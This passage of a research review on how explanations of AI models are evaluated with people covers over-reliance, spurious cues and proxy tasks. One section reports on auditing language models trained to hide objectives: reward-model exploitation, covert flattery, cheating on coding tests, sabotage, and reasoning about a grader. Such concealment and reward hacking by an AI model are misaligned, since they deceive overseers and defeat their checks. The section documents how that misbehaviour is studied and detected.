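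Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers in a formula distract people from the apartment. In the third experiment, people had to study each apartment before they saw the model, and the harm disappeared. It also disappeared when a warning drew attention to the bathrooms. Both results fit this account, but neither experiment measured attention, and the warning may have made everyone doubt the prediction. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, a gap of about 0.16 standard deviations remained despite the warning, though it was not statistically significant.

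The researchers had found the flaw by noticing how much the formula added for each bathroom, and they designed the unusual apartments to exploit it. They were looking for faults, whereas the participants were trying to estimate a price. A clear model can therefore help a developer who is examining it but hinder a user who is working through cases.

### Accepting wrong advice

Many experiments on AI advice use a system that is much more accurate than the people it advises. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight studies in which explanations improved people's accuracy, and in every one the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. In one study, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is this much more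 accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will tend to raise their accuracy, even if they never catch an error.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. After screening, each group had about 100 people. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group saw the AI's advice and confidence. Other groups also saw explanations: highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

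| Beer reviews | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the AI's advice and confidence | 89% |
| The same, plus words supporting the advice | 88% |

In all three tasks, people with AI advice did better than either the AI or people working alone, but explanations added no significant improvement. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Real participants thus showed the same conflict between agreement and error detection as in the invented loan example.

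Book reviews were an exception. For these, explanations raised accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes. The paper's general conclusion that explanations make people more likely to accept advice, whether or not it is right, therefore fits the book reviews less well than the other two tasks.

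People could also use the AI's confidence score, instead of an explanation, to decide when to follow its advice. When the researchers split the 50 beer reviews at the AI's median confidence, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 more confident ones and 18 of the 25 less confident ones. Suppose someone followed the AI on the more confident half and judged the rest alone, with the average unaided accuracy of 82%. They would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 reviews right, or 89%, the same as the group that saw only advice and confidence. The match is partly luck, since the less confident reviews may also have been harder for people, but it shows how much the confidence score alone can help.

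To help people with the less confident half, the researchers highlighted words supporting both sides whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the uncertain advice less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Highlights a researcher chose by hand did not significantly improve accuracy over automatic ones either, although more participants called them useful (53% against 38% in the beer task).

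*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Results did not differ significantly between experiments with and without explanations. But the comparison is of overall accuracy, which can hide opposite effects when the AI's advice is right and when it is wrong.

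### Cues that nobody suspects

A developer has to judge a whole model, not one recommendation. A common fault is relying on a spurious cue, which predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted such cues. For example, they added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained a model that used the tag to estimate a child's stage of development.

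The researchers first compared saliency maps with a map that highlighted only a tag on the X-ray, using a similarity score on which identical images score 1. Across four methods of making saliency maps, the maps for a flawed model that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on tagged X-rays. Maps for a sound model that ignored the tag still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a developer who sees the tag highlighted can't be sure that the model uses it. The maps were also unreliable when the cue was a blurred background, which people can't easily see.

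If the developer doesn't suspect the tag, she may look only at X-rays without one. On these, three of the four methods produced rather different maps for the flawed and sound models, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. That difference might help her notice a problem, but she normally has only one model, and she couldn't tell from an odd-looking map of a wrist that the problem is a hospital tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They told only some participants about possible spurious cues. The explanations included saliency maps; concept tests, which measure how strongly a prediction depends on an idea the user chooses; and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table shows median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

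| Explanation | Unaware, sound model | Unaware, flawed model | Told, sound model | Told, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers concluded that no explanation worked for unaware participants, and that only concept tests worked for those who knew about the cues. However, unaware participants with saliency maps or concept tests gave the flawed model a median rating one point below the sound one, while those without explanations gave both the same median rating. Explanations may have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. Concept tests are also limited because someone has to think of the hospital tag before testing for it.

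*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the way Adebayo and colleagues measured explanations. It finds that explanations often contain a lot of information about a model's reliance on spurious cues, but in forms that people often can't perceive. A program might therefore detect a fault from explanations that don't help a developer find it. This is useful for automatic checks, but it doesn't support the claim that the explanations help people.

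### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues tested experts on a much larger model in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model with the secret aim of giving answers that the scoring programs used in its training would rate highly, even where those programs were mistaken. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three found it. Those three could inspect the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it.

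The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into labelled features. The game shows that experts can find a hidden objective when they have enough access. It can't show how much the explanations contributed, because no team had the training data without access to the model's internal workings. Only one team had limited access, and it may have failed because it lacked access, skill or luck. To measure the effect of the explanations, researchers would need a comparison group with the same data but no explanations.

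In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using AI agents instead of people. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten guesses was right.

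The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it used only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without explaining anything. It had a second language model write the openings of many different texts, which the model under investigation then continued. Five tools that read or altered a model's internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the same tools lowered average success by three to four percentage points.

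One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws regulating AI. In one version of a model with this behaviour, agents uncovered it in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone, and in 8 when they also had a sparse autoencoder. But with either of two tools that only varied the prompts, they uncovered it in 15. In another case, the autoencoder showed features about the format of programming competitions, a good clue that the model cheated on coding tests. The agents did not form the right hypothesis from this evidence, so they asked general questions about programming and missed the cheating.

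Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the training that plants them can leave traces. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied faults that nobody had planted. For example, Google's model Gemma misread a line of code that picks a random number. The code called its two settings "max" and "min" but didn't use them as limits, and Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the settings "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

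They then asked AI agents to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity. None of the tools improved predictions. Their output usually described both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, describes internal activity in ordinary sentences. Its descriptions included a claim that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. The agents could not run the edit themselves, although a real auditor often could, and for the misread code the edit was more informative than a description would have been.

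Developers already use natural language autoencoders to check models before release. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that these autoencoders revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to reason about how someone would grade its work, although neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading. The descriptions the autoencoders produce often contain false claims, which could lead an auditor to look for faults that don't exist. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these false claims by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones during a short final stage of training. Their changes did not make the descriptions noticeably better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which is the kind of thing an auditor needs to know before deciding what to fix.

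In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The result is encouraging, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel. Since conversation alone can uncover planted behaviours, a test of whether explanations help needs to include it as a comparison.

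### Correcting the model

Studies of improvement should measure how well the changed model does on new data. In an early experiment, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) tested EluciDebug, a program that sorted messages by whether they were about ice hockey or baseball. One group saw the words behind each prediction and could add words, remove them or change their importance. The comparison group could only label messages by topic. The group with explanations scored 52% higher on understanding of the program and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. However, this group also had more ways to change the program. Someone who can tell it that "goalie" means hockey may need fewer corrections than someone who has to label messages one by one, even if the program doesn't explain its predictions.

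A year later, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested whether people could use explanations to improve a classifier's performance on new data. The classifier had learned to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism partly by using irrelevant words from the message headers. It did well on similar messages but was right on only about 57% of new web pages. Crowdworkers without expertise in machine learning looked at explanations of its predictions and marked words to remove. After the researchers retrained the classifier without those words, it did better on the new pages. This is good evidence that lay people can improve a model with explanations, but the study had no comparison group that chose words from a list without seeing explanations. People might have recognised many of the irrelevant words without knowing how the classifier used them.

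More recent work often leaves lay people out. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) had a program hide objects in photographs to see what an image classifier relied on. When the program hid the people, the classifier's prediction that a photograph contained a tennis racket changed 63% of the time. They retrained the classifier on photographs with some objects added or removed, and it became more accurate on those where people didn't help identify the racket. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to language models, which can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure computer code. They looked for internal patterns that seemed to represent unwanted ideas and blocked them during training. This made harmful answers about ten times rarer without reducing performance on the original task.

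These results show that explanations can guide a successful repair. But the researchers designed both the explanations and the corrections, so we can't tell from these results whether other developers would find the same faults or choose equally good repairs.

The choice of new data also affects whether a correction appears to help. If a developer stops the X-ray model from using the hospital tag, the corrected model may score lower than the flawed one on X-rays with the same tags, because it can no longer use a clue that still works on those images. On X-rays without tags, the correction should help. A developer therefore needs to test the model on new data from the places where people will use it, and check that fixing one fault hasn't created others.

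Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of editing prompts. The models became better at predicting whether an edit would change their own answers, even in kinds of cases that were not in the training data. These predictions may help users find a model's faults, but the training was not designed to remove those faults.

### Are control and improvement separate purposes?

Control and improvement both require someone to find a fault, and in these experiments finding it was often the hardest part. An explanation that hides the role of a hospital tag is as bad for a doctor deciding whether to rely on the model as for a developer trying to repair it. Researchers testing only whether people can find a fault don't need to choose between the two purposes.

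Control and improvement have different requirements once someone has found a model's mistake, because repairing the model takes more knowledge than avoiding the mistake. A programmer who knows that "max" and "min" cause Gemma to make errors can rename them, but a developer who retrains Gemma needs a correction that also works on code nobody has examined.

Similarly, a buyer who notices that the apartment model overvalues bathrooms can lower her own estimate. But to improve the formula, a developer has to work out what an extra bathroom is worth in apartments of different sizes, which requires sales data as well as an explanation. The developer might even find the error from the sales data alone.

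## Do simplified tests predict how explanations work in use?

Much of the evidence on justification and control comes from people doing simplified tasks, such as crowdworkers judging beer reviews. Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme assumes that simplified tasks predict real use and that formal measures predict how well people do. Studies of both assumptions suggest that simplified tasks and formal measures can identify very bad explanations but are unreliable for choosing between reasonable ones.

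### Predicting the AI or making the decision

Many human-grounded studies ask people to predict a model's output, but in real use people usually have their own decision to make. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared these two tasks using photographs of 24 meals and a simulated AI that was right about three quarters of the time.

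In the prediction task, 183 people read how much fat each meal contained and predicted whether the AI would place it above a given level. In the decision task, 102 people judged for themselves whether the meal was above that level. Of these, 18 worked alone, 19 saw the AI's advice, and 65 saw the advice with explanations. Everyone who received explanations saw both photographs of meals that the AI had identified as similar and lists of the ingredients it had recognised.

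| | Prediction task, similar meals | Prediction task, ingredients | Decision task, similar meals | Decision task, ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this kind | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI made an error | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

The kind of explanation people trusted and preferred reversed between the two tasks. Nothing in the prediction task's results suggested that similar meals would help people catch the AI's errors, which matters most if the purpose is control. The results did match on overall accuracy, with no significant difference between the kinds of explanation in either task. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

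They think the prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone judging a meal can skip it and follow the advice. People in the prediction task rated the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding, so people in the decision task may have been more inclined to skip them. They also asked 11 people to do the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, but most were graduate students, who may differ from crowdworkers in other ways.

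Some of the mismatch may also come from a change of purpose rather than a lack of realism, because only the decision task tests control.

Buçinca and colleagues class the decision task as application-grounded because nutrition apps are intended for ordinary people. But the participants were crowdworkers judging photographs of meals they weren't going to eat, so by the 2017 definitions the task is closer to a second human-grounded test. This makes the reversal more worrying, because replacing crowdworkers with loan officers and imaginary cases with real ones would be a much larger change than the one between these two tests.

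Evidence on whether lay people can stand in for experts is mixed. In the retina study, ophthalmologists and novices improved by almost the same amount after training. But Morrison and colleagues found that when people classified birds with an AI's help, incorrect explanations did more harm to non-experts than to experts. Experts may respond like novices when their knowledge doesn't help with the task, as in the retina study, but differently when it lets them notice that an explanation is wrong.

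### Ratings as a shortcut

Asking people which explanation they prefer is easier than measuring what they can do with it. In the meal experiment, a designer who relied on preferences would have chosen the ingredient lists, even though people caught fewer errors with them.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, checked ratings against individual answers. They asked 32 undergraduates to predict a model's outputs for film reviews or income records, before and after seeing one of five kinds of explanation. The model was right on half the cases, so a student who always predicted the true answer would score 50%. The meal experiment lacked this safeguard, so someone who assumed the AI was always right could have used the stated fat content to score about 75% on the prediction task. Participants averaged 64%.

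The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between a rating of 4 and a rating of 5 was −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points for film reviews and −2.6 to +5.3 for income records. There may be a small link, but a researcher couldn't use these ratings to tell which explanations had helped. In the insulin study, too, people's sense of how well they understood had almost no correlation with their ability to predict the system's advice.

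Hase and Bansal also found that results on one simplified test may not predict results on another. Explanations that compared a case with a typical example improved the accuracy of predictions about edited versions of that case by 9.5 points. On new cases, accuracy was 2.6 points lower with this kind of explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both estimates are imprecise. Only two of the study's 20 main comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

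How an explanation is presented can also affect ratings and performance differently. Delaunay and colleagues (2025) compared feature attributions, rules and counterfactuals, each shown as text or as a graphic. The type of explanation mainly affected comprehension, while the format mainly affected confidence. Researchers who measured only confidence could therefore attribute an effect of the format to the explanation itself.

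### From formal measures to people

A common formal measure is faithfulness to the model, also called correctness. One way to estimate it for an image is to delete the highlighted parts, starting with those marked most important. The faster the model's score falls, the more faithful the explanation.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether faithful explanations are also useful in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people and compared six methods of mapping the important areas of an image. Participants studied images with the model's predictions and these maps, then predicted the model's output for new images without maps. The table shows two of the six methods, with accuracy averaged over three rounds of testing.

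| What the model distinguished | No map | Saliency | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| Leaves from two plant families | 75% | 85% | 83% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 60% | 60% | 54% |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method for the huskies and wolves, where the model relied on the background instead of the animal. Saliency was among the least useful there, but the most useful for the leaves. No method significantly helped with the foxes. A researcher who tested only one of these tasks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

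Faithfulness scores didn't predict which methods would help. In the two tasks where maps were useful, some of the most faithful methods were the least useful. Six methods per task are too few to measure this relationship precisely. The methods also differed in how cluttered their maps were, which could hide a benefit of faithfulness.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. When a map highlights an ear, people can't tell whether its width or its pointed tip matters. Maps were less useful when the highlighted areas of the two kinds of image looked alike, which supports this explanation.

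The leaf task comes closest to explaining to discover, because most people don't know how to tell these leaves apart and could learn a strategy from the model. But an answer counted as correct if it matched the model's prediction, so the experiment tested what participants knew about the model rather than about leaves.

A more direct approach is to change only the correctness of an explanation. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, with 200 people and an invented task. Participants saw a jagged line and predicted whether a simulated AI would label it A or B. The label depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained an added peak or an added dip, which was hard to spot among the line's random movements. A heatmap marked this stretch, but for three of the four groups the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so that it covered only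 part of the stretch. Everyone had 20 practice cases with feedback, then 20 test cases without it.

| Overlap between the heatmap and the important stretch | Average accuracy on the test cases |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, which is good evidence that correctness can affect understanding. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the data fit both no loss and a loss of almost 15 points.

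Baer and colleagues describe the pattern as a threshold because reducing the overlap from 70% to 55% did little further harm. But people with 70% overlap were already close to guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much further. An easier task might have shown a steadier decline.

Even with fully correct heatmaps, some people did very well and others stayed near chance. Some who accurately predicted the AI's outputs still described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what it used, so a good score on forward simulation doesn't guarantee that someone can state the rule. This is a serious problem for discovery, because a scientist has to say what she has found before anyone can test it.

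The study also found that people's ratings of the explanations correlated with their own accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. Ratings therefore did not indicate understanding when the explanations were faulty, and those are the explanations a researcher most needs to detect.

These results support using formal measures to screen explanations before user studies. Rong and colleagues recommend that explanations first pass automatic tests of faithfulness, because a user study might otherwise measure only a placebo effect. Screening also protects participants from learning something false. Spitzer and colleagues found that people who had received incorrect explanations while classifying buildings by architectural style did worse on their own afterwards. But a small gain in a faithfulness score is weak evidence that people will understand more.

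Combining several formal measures may not solve the problem. Liedeker and colleagues tried every combination of seven measures, 127 in all, to predict people's ratings of counterfactuals. On average, even their best type of statistical model did worse than giving every explanation the average rating. Adding measures often made the predictions less accurate, though the models had few explanations to learn from. Since ratings are a poor guide to performance, a measure that fails to predict ratings might still predict performance.

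### Language models in place of participants

Several teams have tried replacing participants with language models, which are faster and cheaper to test. These tests are functionally grounded, so researchers still have to show that the results match those from people.

Kenny and colleagues argue that a language model can be useful even if its scores differ from people's, as long as it ranks explanations in the same order. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be people's average scores with two explanations, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the amounts by which the language model's scores differ from them. The order is certain to stay the same if

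|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

In the experiment on blood alcohol, people scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations and 61.4% with causal ones, a gap of 2.2 points. If a language model scored 20 points too high with both, the order would stay the same. If it scored 20 points too high with counterfactual explanations and 23 too high with causal ones, the order would reverse. Language models should therefore be most reliable when some explanations work much better than others, and least reliable when a researcher is choosing between two that are almost equally good.

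Kenny and colleagues also used the language models to repeat a study in which 70 healthcare professionals had tried to improve a model by changing its training data. The professionals did best with explanations of both the data and the model, next best with explanations of the data alone, and worst with explanations of the model alone. Twelve of the 14 language models tended towards this order, but the agreement was clear for only five once the researchers allowed for random variation. The language models received a screenshot and written summaries, whereas the professionals had worked with an interactive program.

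An earlier attempt, *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), reproduced most of the conclusions of a user study on counterfactual and causal explanations, but the results varied with the language model used and with details such as whether the model had a memory. *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models to predict another model's outputs from explanations, sensibly presents such tests as an approximation that can justify running a study with people.

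Other researchers use language models to evaluate explanations. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had one language model rate explanations on eight qualities, such as clarity and faithfulness, while playing a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with people's, where 1 would mean the same order. The team does not treat the model's ratings as a direct substitute for human judgements. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) examines ratings from 14 language models as a way to compare early versions of an explanation.

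Even if a language model imitated people's ratings perfectly, the ratings would show only which explanations people like, and people liked the ingredient lists that left them worse at catching errors. If the purpose is discovery, the model should at least have to learn something from the explanation and apply it to new cases. But it might still learn from an explanation that is too long or technical for a novice.

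### How many papers test explanations on people?

Estimates of how often researchers test explanations on people range from under 1% to about a third, mainly because each review counted something different. Suh and colleagues report their own count and results from Nauta and colleagues (2023), who reviewed papers from leading AI conferences, and Wells and Bednarz (2021), who reviewed work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Keane and colleagues (2021) counted methods for producing counterfactuals, not papers.

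| Review | What it counted | Share tested on people |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract | 0.7% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 conference papers | About 20% |
| Keane and colleagues | 100 methods for producing counterfactuals | 21% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning | 32% |

Suh and colleagues started from the broadest set of papers. It would include papers by a hospital team that used an existing method to explain its model, as well as by researchers who had invented a new method and had more reason to test it. To find tests on people, they kept papers whose title or abstract had a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "evaluation", "test" or "feedback". Of the 253 papers left, they dropped 16 as off topic, read the other 237, and found tests on people in 128,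 or 54%.

That search doesn't match the phrase "user study", so it would have missed papers such as Baer and colleagues', whose abstract reports a user study with 200 people. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine in ten tests, the true share would be only about 7%. Reaching the 20% that Nauta and colleagues found would take about 3,650 papers with tests on people, more than 28 times as many as the search identified. Missed papers may explain part of the gap, but the broader set probably explains some of it too.

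The shares for conference papers and counterfactual methods are therefore better guides to how often people who develop explanations test them. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites another low figure, 5% of 381 papers, but this counts only papers that focused on evaluating explanation methods, so it might leave out papers that introduce a method and test it briefly on people.

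Tests on people can be poor. Of the 128 papers Suh and colleagues identified, 13 didn't say how many people took part, and several had only two or three experts. Many did little more than ask participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation.

Suh and colleagues would exempt some papers on scientific discovery from testing explanations on people, because experts can check the discovered principles directly. This is reasonable if a paper claims only that the principle is true. A paper that also claims the explanation helps scientists make discoveries still needs to test it on people and include a comparison group that gets no explanation.

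## Are these the right purposes to distinguish?

Adadi and Berrada based their four purposes on what researchers had written, so the list may not match what people want from explanations. Surveys and interviews suggest the list is useful but incomplete. Helping someone make an ordinary decision doesn't clearly fit any of the four purposes, and some of the purposes combine aims that need different explanations.

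### Do different purposes call for different explanations?

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked people to imagine six situations: improving a model, assessing its abilities, making a decision with its help, adjusting how it works for them, learning about a subject, and auditing the model. For each situation, people rated how important twelve qualities of an explanation were, from 1 to 5.

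One group was made up of 35 experts on explainable AI, mostly researchers, who each considered one of five applications, such as loan decisions or medical diagnosis. The other group was 32 crowdworkers who owned financial assets. They considered an investment assistant. Before the survey, these end-users practised telling the twelve qualities apart. They skipped the questions about improving a model because most had no experience of doing so.

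The table shows average ratings for seven of the qualities in three of the situations. The experts' rating comes first, then the end-users'.

| Quality | Making a decision | Adjusting the system | Learning about a subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to how the model works | 4.14 / 4.31 | 4.26 / 4.38 | 4.20 / 4.28 |
| Stable across similar cases | 3.83 / 3.94 | 4.00 / 4.19 | 4.17 / 4.38 |
| Complete (covers everything the model uses) | 3.11 / 3.59 | 3.80 / 3.72 | 4.00 / 4.09 |
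| Easy to understand | 3.97 / 4.19 | 3.63 / 3.81 | 4.14 / 4.25 |
| Interactive (answers follow-up questions) | 4.29 / 3.81 | 4.31 / 3.97 | 3.86 / 4.03 |
| Personalised | 3.43 / 3.75 | 2.94 / 4.09 | 3.57 / 4.06 |
| New or surprising | 3.20 / 3.16 | 2.91 / 2.88 | 3.17 / 3.06 |

The experts' priorities depended on the situation, though the result was only modestly significant (*p* = 0.038). Their priorities did not differ significantly between applications. Ratings of completeness varied most, from 3.11 for making a decision to 4.00 for learning and 4.37 for auditing. This makes sense because someone deciding one case can ignore parts of the model that don't affect it. But both groups rated faithfulness and openness about the model's uncertainty highly in every situation. Different purposes may therefore call for different priorities more than for entirely different explanations.

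The low ratings for novelty are surprising, because nobody can discover anything from an explanation that contains nothing new. The wording may have put people off, since someone learning about investment might want reliable facts more than "new or surprising" ones. The survey also didn't include a situation about scientific research, where Liao and colleagues accept that an explanation may be useful because it is novel.

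The two groups disagreed most clearly about personalisation. For adjusting a system, end-users rated it 4.09 and experts 2.94. The evidence that they disagreed about interactivity is weak. Liao and colleagues report that experts valued it more, and suggest that end-users would rather have a system adapt to them than have to question it, but averaged over the five situations that both groups rated, experts gave it 4.03 and end-users 3.91. The groups also did not differ significantly in how their priorities changed between situations.

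Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights when choosing an explanation. If *w* is the importance of a quality in a given situation and *s* is how well an explanation scores on it, the explanation's total is

Σ *w* · *s*

Suppose a full set of rules scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.4 for ease of understanding, while a similar past case scores 0.3 and 0.9. With the experts' weights for making a decision, the rules get 3.11 × 0.9 + 3.97 × 0.4 = 4.39, and the past case gets 4.51. With their weights for learning, the rules score higher, 5.26 to 4.93. The method is simple, but it lets one quality make up for another, so an explanation that misrepresents the model could still get a high total by being easy to understand.

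All of these ratings are opinions about imagined situations, and people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them. Miller describes an experiment by Vasilyeva and colleagues in which people preferred explanations that suited the goal of their task, but this is also evidence about preferences.

### What do users want explanations for?

In *Invisible Users*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023) interviewed 32 lay people for a study called EUCA (end-user-centred explainable AI). Participants imagined using AI to price a house, check their risk of diabetes, decide whether to buy a self-driving car, or prepare for an exam on birds. For each task, the researchers gave them several goals and a set of cards, each showing one kind of explanation or background information. Participants chose the cards that would help with each goal.

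The table shows how often they chose four of the cards for four of the goals.

| Card | Learning from the AI | Improving one's own outcome | Detecting bias | Resolving a disagreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 8 of 14 | 11 of 22 | 12 of 20 | 28 of 46 |
| Counterfactual example | 8 of 14 | 18 of 22 | 2 of 20 | 13 of 46 |
| If-then rule | 12 of 14 | 3 of 22 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 46 |
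| The AI's accuracy | 0 of 14 | 4 of 22 | 12 of 20 | 20 of 46 |

These are large differences, but the goals came with different tasks. Participants considered learning only for the bird exam, and improving their own outcome only for houses and diabetes. They may have preferred rules for learning because written rules suit birds. They chose rules 12 times out of 14 for each of the three goals that appeared only in the bird task (learning, telling similar birds apart and writing a report). The number who chose counterfactuals varied more across these goals, from 10 for telling birds apart to 4 for writing a report, so the goal probably mattered too.

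Goals that people bring to a system themselves are better evidence than goals that researchers give them. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The researchers had no access to the app's model, so they showed participants mock explanations of three real identifications, two of them wrong. They then asked what people would do with such explanations:

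- Fourteen wanted to become better at identifying birds themselves.
- Seven wanted to judge when to trust the app.
- Four wanted to take better photographs or recordings for it.
- Three, all with a strong background in AI, wanted to give its developers more useful feedback.

These counts come from open-ended interviews, so other participants may have had the same aims without mentioning them. Kim, Watkins and colleagues think learning was popular because Merlin is better at identifying birds than most of its users are. People may be less interested in learning from a system that does something they already do well.

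People who want to learn from explanations won't necessarily do so. In Chiaburu and colleagues' study of wild bees, people who saw explanations did no better afterwards than people who saw only predictions. The format may be one reason, because some of the explanations were similar photographs, which many Merlin users found too vague to be useful. Most Merlin users preferred explanations that matched a part of the bird, such as its wing, with the same part in other photographs. The Merlin study didn't measure learning, so it would be worth testing whether these explanations teach people more.

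### What do the four purposes leave out?

The next table is one way to match the goals from these studies to Adadi and Berrada's purposes.

| Purpose | Liao and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | Kim, Watkins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justify | None | Discussing a decision with others, writing a report | None |
| Control | Auditing, adjusting the system | Ensuring safety, detecting bias, resolving disagreement | Judging when to trust the app |
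| Improve | Improving the model | None | Giving feedback to developers |
| Discover | Learning about a subject | Learning from the AI, telling similar cases apart | Identifying birds without the app |
| No clear match | Making a decision, assessing the AI's abilities | Improving one's own outcome, balancing several goals | Taking better photographs or recordings |

Some gaps in the table reflect how the researchers designed their studies. For example, Liao and colleagues deliberately left out contesting a decision. Lay people pricing a house are also unlikely to want to retrain the model.

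Decision support is a more serious omission from the four purposes. Control covers part of it, since a loan officer who overrides bad advice has caught an error. But an officer can also need an explanation of good advice. Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 20%, and the officer has just heard that she is about to start a better-paid job. He needs to know whether the estimate already reflects her new salary, even if the model has made no error.

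Decision support also needs its own measure of success. In the invented example, the same explanations led loan officers to make more correct decisions but catch fewer errors.

Other classifications do include decision support. Rong and colleagues sort user studies by whether they measure trust, understanding, usability, or how well people and AI perform together when people make the final decision. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) starts from the questions that lead people to seek explanations, and pairs "How do I use it?" with the goal of getting one's main task done, which is close to decision support. But questions and measures can't replace purposes, because a result such as more trust can be good or bad.

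"Improve" is also ambiguous. Adadi and Berrada mean improving the model, while the participants in EUCA wanted to raise the price of their house or lower their risk of diabetes. Researchers often study this second aim, called recourse, alongside justification, even though people seeking recourse take the original decision as given.

Taking better photographs is harder to assign to one of the four purposes, because it doesn't change Merlin's model and it prevents mistakes instead of catching them. One participant described the aim as adjusting human behaviour "to get the right answer out of the robot".

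### Are some of the purposes too broad?

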